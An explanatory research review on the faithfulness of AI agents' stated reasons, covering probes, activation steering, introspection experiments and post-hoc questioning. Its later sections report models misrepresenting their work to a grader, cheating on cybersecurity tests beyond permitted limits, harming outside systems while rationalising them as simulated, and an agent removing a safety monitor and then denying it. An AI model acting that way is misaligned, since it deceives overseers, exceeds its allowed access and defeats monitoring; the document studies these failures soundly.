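Arithmetic can show whether a poker agent's conclusion follows from its reasons, but for a shopping agent this is often a matter of opinion. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and checked whether their stated conclusions followed from their reasoning and whether their actions matched those conclusions.

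The second gap was tiny. When the models had to state their decision on a separate line, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against it 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. A program that inferred the decision from phrases in the running text reported a 26% mismatch for Haiku. Sentences like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" often caused it to infer the wrong decision.

To study the other gap, Wang made the models write down their equity (the share of the pot they expected to win on average), their pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call) and a rule. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and its pot odds as 0.167, and restated the rule, which required a raise. It called instead, and the reason it gave was that its hand had only "marginal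 strength".

Such misapplications made up 33.4% of the 653 Haiku errors that Wang could classify. Another 37.8% began with a poor estimate of equity, and the rest were close decisions. All but one of the 218 misapplications were too cautious. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out qualitative caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Misapplications made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classified errors, so the problem varies between models.

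Wang places the faithfulness gap between reasoning and conclusion. Haiku may instead have given its real reason, and the rule may not have affected its choice. The prompt had dictated the rule, and the remark about marginal strength fits what Haiku did. Either way, a reader can spot this kind of gap without an experiment. If the ticket agent wrote that a refund was worth $10 to the user and then bought the non-refundable ticket to save $4, a reader could tell from its text that something else had decided the purchase.

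### One-sided justifications

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what models write when they give in to someone's opinion. They asked six older models about 6,000 questions, half of which had no correct answer. Some prompts added that the user, or a Stanford professor, favoured a particular answer. Feng and colleagues then looked at cases where the model switched from its original answer to the suggested one.

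Three PhD students read 200 of these texts and described how each justified the change. GPT-4o condensed their descriptions into categories, and a language model used these to label the remaining texts. Its labels agreed fairly well with the students' (κ = 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The categories below are for questions without a correct answer. The examples are invented and assume the user has said that the reseller is probably best.

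| Pattern | Definition | In the ticket case |
|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness | Only the advantages of the chosen option, or only the drawbacks of the other | "The reseller is cheaper and has tickets for the right day" |
| Trivialising costs | A drawback dismissed without a real reason | "There are no refunds, but that is minor" |
| Forced justification | Weak excuses, invented fears or moral absolutes | "The museum's site might crash during payment" |
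| Inconsistency | An argument for one option, then a choice of the other | "A refund matters here, so I'll use the reseller" |
| False compromise | A middle way that isn't a real option | "I'll use the reseller but bear in mind that refunds matter" |

The most common pattern on these questions was one-sided reasoning. On questions with a correct answer, it was reasoning that supported a different answer, or none, and then suddenly switched to the suggested one. Feng and colleagues also analysed the style of three models' texts and found that length, grammar and tone hardly changed when the prompt contained an opinion.

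Writing out the reasoning usually made models less likely to give in. When the professor disagreed with a correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the professor's answer 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often with reasoning, 25% of the time compared with 16% without it.

The catalogue can help in choosing which rationales to test, but a match is only weak evidence that a rationale is unfaithful. Feng and colleagues applied the categories only to answers that had followed the suggestion, so their results don't show how often ordinary answers are just as one-sided. A one-sided rationale such as "cheapest option" could still be faithful if the agent compared only prices.

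Reading more of an agent's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor judge the agent, even with current models. Exame reports a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Persuasive justifications in the reasoning are one possible cause, but OpenAI published neither an explanation nor the number of records. In other tests that Exame mentions, monitors found problems that the actions alone didn't reveal when they could also read the reasoning.

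### Influences nobody thought to vary

An intervention test can find only the influences that somebody decides to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to generate candidates automatically, but they tested only the features it generated. When they ran the loan experiment five times on one model, they found a gender bias every time and a preference for proficient English four times.

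Changing one feature without changing others is also hard. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed features because the edited applications differed in some other way. Even moving a seller up a list can change more than its position, because the agent may take the order as a sign of quality.

Some causes aren't in the input. Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small model extra training on text full of references to a single tool, and its preference for that tool's provider grew. Changing the tools' descriptions or order might reveal the preference, but not where it came from. An investigator could also miss a cause that is in the input. In the museum ticket example, they might try every order and price on the results page and never think to delete the line in the agent's instructions that favours the reseller.

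## Whether the choice comes before the written reasoning

The ticket agent might choose the reseller before it writes anything about prices. Its written reasoning would then be a rationalisation, however sensible it sounded. Changing the input and rerunning the step shows what affects the choice, but not when the choice forms. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the choice there after the model has read its prompt and before it has written anything.

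### Reading a choice from activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, but they may contain information about what the model will do next. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to extract that information.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

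ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is the list of weights, and ŷ is the predicted probability of a tool call. The researchers found the weights by running the model on many requests, recording whether it called a tool each time, and fitting the probe to those records. They then tested the probe on requests that were not used to fit it.

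The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random request on which the model called a tool than to a random request on which it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike with the percentage of correct predictions, a probe can't get a high AUROC just by always predicting the more common outcome.

### Tool calls predicted before any reasoning

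The experiment covered two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks that test how well a model decides when to use a tool. In the main benchmark, When2Call, each request comes with a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, request missing information or state that the tools can't help.

Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The score dropped early in the reasoning, about 5% of the way through, then rose to nearly 1 by the end.

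A probe shows only that the activations predict the choice. To find out whether they influence it, Esakkiraja and colleagues used activation steering, which means adding something to the activations while the model runs. They averaged the activations from requests that led to a tool call (μ₊), did the same for requests that didn't (μ₋), and took the difference as the direction of a tool call:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

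h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is the altered one, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. The table gives the share of choices that changed at the strongest setting, each measured on 100 held-out requests.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls that steering prevented | Tool calls that steering produced |
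|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered the model with a direction of similar size from the unrelated task of judging whether statements are true or false. This steering changed none of the choices.

The reasoning that accompanied the changed choices is more troubling. In one case, a user says "play baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B writes that it cannot play audio and declines. With steering, it again writes that the tool only adjusts the volume, but concludes that because the user wants the song and this is the function it has, the correct action is to set the volume to 100.

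Steering can also stop a model from taking a sensible action. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally runs the search. When it was steered away from tools, it reasoned that the search might need a state as well as a city, then told the user that the query was incomplete, an explanation the user would have no reason to doubt.

Two language models compared the steered reasoning with the original and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on 161 of the changes towards a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered reasoning invented facts, default values or wishes of the user, and in another 48 it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. Changes away from a tool call looked different. The judges found invented support in only 4 of the 88 on which they agreed, and more often saw long hedging or a change of direction partway through. The contrast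 probably reflects the requests. A model that has to call a tool where none fits, or where information is missing, must make something up. (The judges also knew which response was the steered one, which may have affected their labels.)

### A decision that became readable only at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without written reasoning. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that figure fell to 23.2%, but the model missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken. Turning on the reasoning therefore changed the assistant's choices rather than only revealing how it made them.

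A probe applied before the reasoning began predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, and the difference is smaller than the spread of either estimate. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

The flat stretch before the late jump is more informative than the jump itself, because by the time of the jump the model has usually written out its conclusion, and the probe may simply pick that up. A simple probe might have missed a decision that was there all along. Mendi and Bent partly addressed this by training a second version of the model to output its decision directly, without reasoning. The same kind of probe, at the same position, read that model's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.621 from the text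 alone. The method can therefore detect an early decision, at least in a model trained to make one.

They also tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect came from disturbing the format, which pushed the model back towards speaking all the time. The difference of 12.6 points is a better measure of how much the content mattered than either figure alone. Zaman and Srivastava's test, which replaced reasoning with three dots, had no control for format, so some of the changes they found may have had the same cause.

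### Better reasons without more faithful ones

Each conversation in Mendi and Bent's data gave the assistant one of five kinds of reason to speak, such as a factual error to correct or a term to define. They could therefore compare the reason the model wrote with the correct one. Before reinforcement learning, the model named the correct kind in 37.8% of cases. It did so in 42.5% after training that rewarded only correct decisions, and in 47.4% when the training also rewarded reliance on the reasoning.

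An explanation that names the correct kind of opening tells the reader why an assistant should speak at that point, but it may be wrong about why this assistant spoke. Mendi and Bent trained a probe to identify the kind of opening from the activations, and looked at cases where the untrained model's written reason differed from the correct one. After the reasoning, the probe's answer matched the written reason in 40% of these cases and the correct one in 20%. Before the reasoning, it did not match either one significantly more often than the other. The model seems to have formed the written reason while writing, and the later match may only mean that the probe was detecting what the model had just written.

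The training meant to increase faithfulness didn't do so by the study's own measure. It gave the model extra reward when finishing its reasoning led to a different decision from cutting the reasoning short. A model can earn that reward by making its decision depend on the format, regardless of what the text contains. In three training runs, the filler-controlled measure fell from 12.6 points before training to 6.3, 8.0 and 11.0.

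The percentages for stated reasons are also unreliable. A language model assigned the categories, and two people who labelled 120 of the same texts agreed with each other on only 38.3% of them.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The two studies may disagree partly because their tasks differ. It is obvious whether a volume control can play a song, but judging when to join a conversation was hard for Qwen3-8B. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared easy and hard tasks directly, using two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and two multiple-choice tests. The easier test, MMLU-Redux, has mostly questions that a model can answer from memory, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of graduate-level scientific reasoning.

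At many points in each piece of reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

1. A probe read the activations so far. Ordinary probes on a single token did little better than chance, so this one learned which tokens to give weight to and combined them.
2. The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer at once.
3. Another language model read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or replied that the text didn't yet show one.

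Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the first two methods find the answer well before the reader of the text can. The text then reads as if the model were still working towards an answer it already has. The researchers measured this as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning, which is near zero when the two rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even its reasoning on hard questions was partly performative.

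On an easy question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave one answer a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change.

Much of the text on such questions is also unnecessary. The researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the model's performance on the easy test and used 68% fewer tokens.

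Passages where the model backtracks or has a sudden realisation are a better sign that it is working something out. Boppana and colleagues write that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, but their figures show a weaker pattern. DeepSeek-R1 produced 0.045 such passages per step in ordinary responses and 0.020 in those where the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. They also could not establish whether the passages come before or after the shifts, because the order varied between models and tests.

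The ticket purchase is a fairly easy choice, so if this pattern extends to agents, several paragraphs comparing the two sellers could well be performative.

### From "predictable early" to "decided early"

An accurate early probe may mean that the model has already decided, but none of the three studies rules out every other explanation.

The prompt alone may determine which action the model takes. Before the model writes anything, everything in its activations comes from the prompt. If a user asks for the weather and the only available tool reports the weather, anyone who reads the request can predict the call, so a probe that predicts it doesn't show that the model has already decided. A probe should therefore at least beat a classifier that sees only the text. Mendi and Bent's probe did so for the model they had trained to answer directly, but only barely for the one that reasoned. On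 complete conversations, as opposed to short reconstructed extracts, the early probe for the reasoning model had a modest advantage. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such comparison. When2Call includes requests that come without any tools, and the model's choice on those must be easy to predict from the text.

Even if the probe clearly outperforms the text classifier, that doesn't show the choice came before the reasoning, because the probe may have detected the model's understanding of the situation rather than its choice. Before the reasoning began, Mendi and Bent's probes could identify which of the five kinds of opening a conversation contained about 51% of the time, compared with 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The model already represented the kind of situation it was in, although its decision was hardly readable yet. Similarly, a probe might predict the purchase correctly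 by detecting that the reseller is cheaper, before the agent has weighed the price against the refund.

Forced answers avoid part of this problem because they come from the model itself. If DeepSeek-R1 gives the same answer immediately as it does after a page of reasoning, the reasoning didn't change the answer. But a model that can answer immediately hasn't necessarily decided, and it may still use the text to check itself.

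A model's answer can also change during its reasoning. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python code prints. From the start, its activations favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38 the model identified the language as Python 3. It corrected its answer in the text, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Someone who had read only the early activations would have confidently predicted the wrong answer.

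In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, the probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end just over 80% of the time. Some of the mismatches are probably probe errors, but in others the model may have changed its choice while reasoning. The best evidence against such changes comes from the easy questions in *Reasoning Theater*. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% before the reasoning began and never fell below that.

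Steering may put the model in a state that it would never reach by itself. In most of the experiments, the strongest setting added twelve times the average difference between the two groups of requests. The unrelated direction rules out the possibility that any push of that size would change the choice, but it doesn't show that any real prompt would make the model behave this way. At the weakest setting, steering changed between 3% and 29% of choices.

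The timing of the steering matters too. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The steering could therefore have changed the choice by altering the reasoning as the model wrote it. Their results give some reason to think so. On When2Call, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool changed 62% of choices when the model reasoned first and only 29% when it didn't. If the choice were already fixed before the reasoning, letting the model reason should have made little difference. A cleaner test would steer only at the last token of the prompt.

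The steering results show that these models can write fluent reasons for a choice that had a different cause. We don't yet know how often they do this without steering.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so no probe will detect "takes the first result" unless someone thinks to train one for it. Newer tools are meant to describe in ordinary language whatever an activation contains.

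Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, giving R(z). Training reduces the average error

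L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

so a description scores well if it contains enough information to recover the original numbers. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation between activations. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* acknowledges, nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Reconstruction is a substitute for that check.

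In one of their cases, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that figure over the tool's. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this account. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

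In a second case, which bears more directly on reasons for actions, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it. Its written output mentioned neither the grader nor the intent to mislead it.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at a single token of the prompt, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers more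 common than steering with a random direction did. The same kind of edit worked only about half the time in another test, where they tried to change the model's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse".

The main weakness is that the descriptions often contain made-up claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are right more often than specific details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test these patterns only on claims about the input text, because a claim such as "the model is trying to mislead a grader" can't be checked against any text. They recommend using the tool to generate hypotheses and then testing those by other means. For the museum ticket, a description that repeatedly mentioned the order of the list would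 be a good reason to swap the sellers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In their preliminary tests, the new version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

Written reasoning may be getting less informative, which Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had already used Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool to audit Claude Opus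 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment.

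## Asking an agent for its reasons afterwards

Most people who use an agent can't read its activations, but they can ask it why it chose an action, and it will almost always answer. OpenAI's 2023 paper on agents warned that such answers are likely to be confabulated. How far to trust an answer depends on what the model based it on.

### Three sources for one answer

Suppose the ticket agent replies, "The reseller cost less." It may have got this by rereading the trace, since both prices are still in the conversation. It may have relied on general knowledge. People often buy the cheaper of two similar tickets, so price is a plausible reason to give whether or not it affected this purchase. Or the answer may depend on the process that led to the purchase, in which case the agent would tend to mention the order of the list if that had determined its choice.

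An agent's answer about why it acted is a self-report only if the answer depends on the process that produced the action. Other answers can still be correct, but a different model or a person could give them equally well after reading the same trace.

A model can in principle report why it chose an action, because when it answers a follow-up question, it draws on the activations it computed for earlier parts of the conversation, and these may still contain whatever led to the choice. But the model may not use that information in its answer, and an agent that replaces a long history with a summary to save space loses some of those activations.

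### How well people explain their own choices

Psychologists have long had the same doubt about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which something had measurably influenced people's behaviour, and checked whether they could name it. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

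Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that they explain their behaviour using theories about what usually causes it. Part of their evidence was that observers who had only heard about a situation guessed much the same causes as the people who had been in it. On this view, people are right about their reasons when the usual cause happens to be the real one.

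Critics replied that some of the tests were unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, noted that a participant who sees only one version of an experiment can't know how people behaved in the other. They thought researchers should ask when people have access to their mental processes rather than whether they do. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argued that position may not have been the direct cause of the stocking choices. If shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest one when they saw no difference, they were right to deny choosing by position. The ticket agent raises the same problem, because "I took the first result" and "I stopped once I found a suitable ticket" could describe the same process.

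In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes citing a feature that only that face had, such as earrings. These explanations were about as specific and confident as explanations of real choices. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

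The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, but not that they make up their reasons for choices they did make. Little depended on which face they preferred, either. Better questioning helps people notice the swaps. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with an interviewer who guided some participants through recalling how they had decided. Those participants noticed 80% of the swaps.

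An investigator could play the same trick on an agent by editing its trace to show a purchase from the museum, then asking why it bought there. If the agent replied that a refund was well worth $4, it could only have drawn that answer from the trace or from general knowledge, because it never chose the museum.

### Teaching a model preferences and asking for them back

To show that a model can report on its own process, an experiment has to rule out the other two sources. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) by giving models preferences that nobody could guess and then asking the models about them in a separate conversation.

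They invented 100 settings, each with a named character making one kind of decision. In one, the fictional spy Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum systems that differ in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute. The character always preferred the option with the higher score:

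score(o) = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, on a common scale, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. Bourne was as likely to want a noisy vacuum as a quiet one.

The first experiment had three stages:

1. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training data never included the weights.
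2. They had the trained models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were actually using.
3. In fresh conversations, they asked the models to consider such a choice and report only how heavily they weighted each attribute, without giving the choice itself. They averaged the answers to ten such prompts per character.

The models couldn't see any earlier choices when they answered, and they couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense because the weights were random. The table gives the correlations for all three experiments. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

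| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and the random weights behind the training choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reported and actual weights for native preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Reports by the original model and weights in use by the trained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

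For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues asked models without the new preferences the same questions and compared their answers with the weights the trained models used. The near-zero result shows that general knowledge was not enough to guess those weights. It doesn't measure how accurately the original models described their own preferences.

In the second experiment, they trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlation rose to about 0.75. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

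The third experiment used 100 characters and decisions that had not appeared in training, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, so the models had to rely on preferences they already had. Training on accurate reports about the earlier characters also improved the models' reports about the new ones.

This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of self-report because the models could again be drawing on general knowledge. A model that assumes Jean Valjean would want cheap, filling cereal could use that assumption both to choose for him and to report his weights. Training may have taught the models to express such assumptions better on a scale from −100 to +100. Asking a different model to guess the same weights would help settle whether general knowledge explains the result.

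Even the first experiment has two possible explanations. The models may have drawn on the process that produces their choices, or learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught them to describe themselves that way, without any introspection. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test which explanation is right. The difference matters most to a user when an agent behaves unusually, because a learned self-description would still give the usual reason, while real access to the process might reveal the unusual one.

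### What a correlation means for one answer

Suppose a user asks whether price or speed counted for more in the ticket purchase. If reported and actual weights follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that a report puts two attributes in the right order is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

An untrained model's answer (r = 0.5) would be right about 67% of the time and a trained model's (r = 0.75) about 77%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. These percentages are rough because the weights in the experiment weren't exactly normal. An auditor could learn a good deal by asking about hundreds of purchases, but a user who asks about only one couldn't rely much on the answer.

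The user's position is also harder than these figures suggest. The models reported how much weight they generally gave to five attributes, which the question listed for them, rather than why they made a particular choice. A user who asks "why?" lists no attributes, so the agent might never mention the order of the sellers, just as position never came up in the stockings study.

### Asking for a reason can change the choice

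Asking for a reason after a purchase can't change the purchase, but many interfaces request a reason along with each action. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested whether requesting a reason this way affects the action. They gave 20 language models pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a guaranteed 3,500. They asked for the choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. The models answered each version ten times.

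Asking for an explanation changed the choices, mostly in conversational models, which haven't been trained for mathematical reasoning. When asked for a one-sentence explanation, most of these models moved closer to picking the gamble with the higher average payoff (here the 80% chance, worth 4,000 on average). Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead moved away from the higher payoff with either kind of explanation. Of the reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models.

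Ge and colleagues measure this stability as

consistency = 1 − average over choices of (max p − min p)

where p is how often the model picks a given option, and the maximum and minimum are taken over the three kinds of request. If the ticket agent bought from the reseller in 75% of runs with no request for a reason, 60% when it had to give a sentence and 70% when it had to give a calculation, its consistency on that choice would be 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

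The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, in various forms, and didn't separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards. An explanation written before the answer letter could have influenced the choice, as any written reasoning might. If the letter came first, the request alone must have made the difference. Either way, an investigator who adds "and say why" to the prompt for a rerun is studying a slightly different agent from the one that bought the ticket.

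### Newer models under questioning

Researchers have since questioned much more capable models than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. They had no known weights to check the answers against, so they compared what the models said with what the models had done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave five leading models 475 runs each on cybersecurity exercises. All five sometimes cheated by going outside the permitted limits. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

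Anthropic questioned one model, Claude Mythos 5, in more detail after a serious incident. The model had been told that its security exercise was cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left the exercise connected. The model took harmful actions against outside systems while writing that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic at first reported that the model had acted because it believed this, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs.

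To test the model's account, Anthropic cut the record of the run at many points, inserted a question from a human, and sampled the model's answers. One question was whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it said yes in up to 88% of its answers. Much later in the run, the figure was close to zero, even though there was more evidence by then that the network was real. The figure jumped to about 40% after the software replaced the long history with a summary.

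That jump suggests that the answers came largely from the text in front of the model. Another comparison supports this. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each tool result from the run in isolation, and took 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. A general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response from a pointed one about the internet. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the questioner asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. An unreleased Anthropic model in a similar incident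 was more forthcoming and acknowledged its biased reasoning when questioned.

### Justifications that erred in one direction

In July 2026, Mythos 5 also acted against outsiders during AISI's own tests, in 9 of 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its investigation in October as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far. According to The Indian Express, they then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would do harm.

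The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

The mistakes all favoured continuing. According to The Indian Express, Mythos 5 never argued invalidly that a target was real. A model that was merely bad at telling real people from simulated ones should sometimes have erred that way too. The pattern is still compatible with a sincere mistake if the model started out with a strong expectation of being in a test, which it usually is during such exercises. (In the rebuilt versions, the people really were simulated, so its conclusion was true even though its arguments were bad.)

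A second finding is harder to explain as a sincere mistake. The researchers edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of harmful actions didn't fall. If "they are only simulated" had been the reason for acting, the edit should have lowered that rate. Anthropic found much the same in its own incident. At one point in the run, adding signs of a real network made the model say the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but the share in which it overstepped its limits stayed around 45%.

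The stated reason did have some bearing on what the model did, however. When Anthropic added a line telling the model outright that the system was live and not a replica, the model stopped pursuing the harmful plan by its original route in every rerun. Weaker evidence had changed only what the model said. AISI's edits did not change the model's actions in this way, perhaps because the situations or the wording differed.

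Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence about a model even if the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. AISI's results come only from security exercises, so they don't show how often agents would justify themselves this way in ordinary work.

### An agent that denied its own change

In the other case from October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor during a routine software task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, the agent told its user that the job was done and didn't mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

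The records could settle this question, because it was about what the agent had done and not why.

In another case in the same report, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol stopped alerts from reaching people, then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. The answer was relevant, because the researcher had asked it not to send any, and it was consistent with the log. But it left out the stopped alerts, which the researcher most needed to know about.

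### Error, rationalisation and deception

An agent can give a false or misleading answer for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. For example, an agent that has lost part of its history needs better records, while one that misleads its user needs different training or closer control.

| | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent gives a false account and has no information against it | Mistakes fall in both directions, and stop when the agent sees the full log |
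| Rationalisation | The agent defends a choice made on other grounds | Mistakes favour the choice, and the action stays the same when the stated reason no longer holds |
| Deception | The agent says something that contradicts its own information, in order to mislead | Answers change with who will read them, and the contrary fact is active inside the model as it answers |

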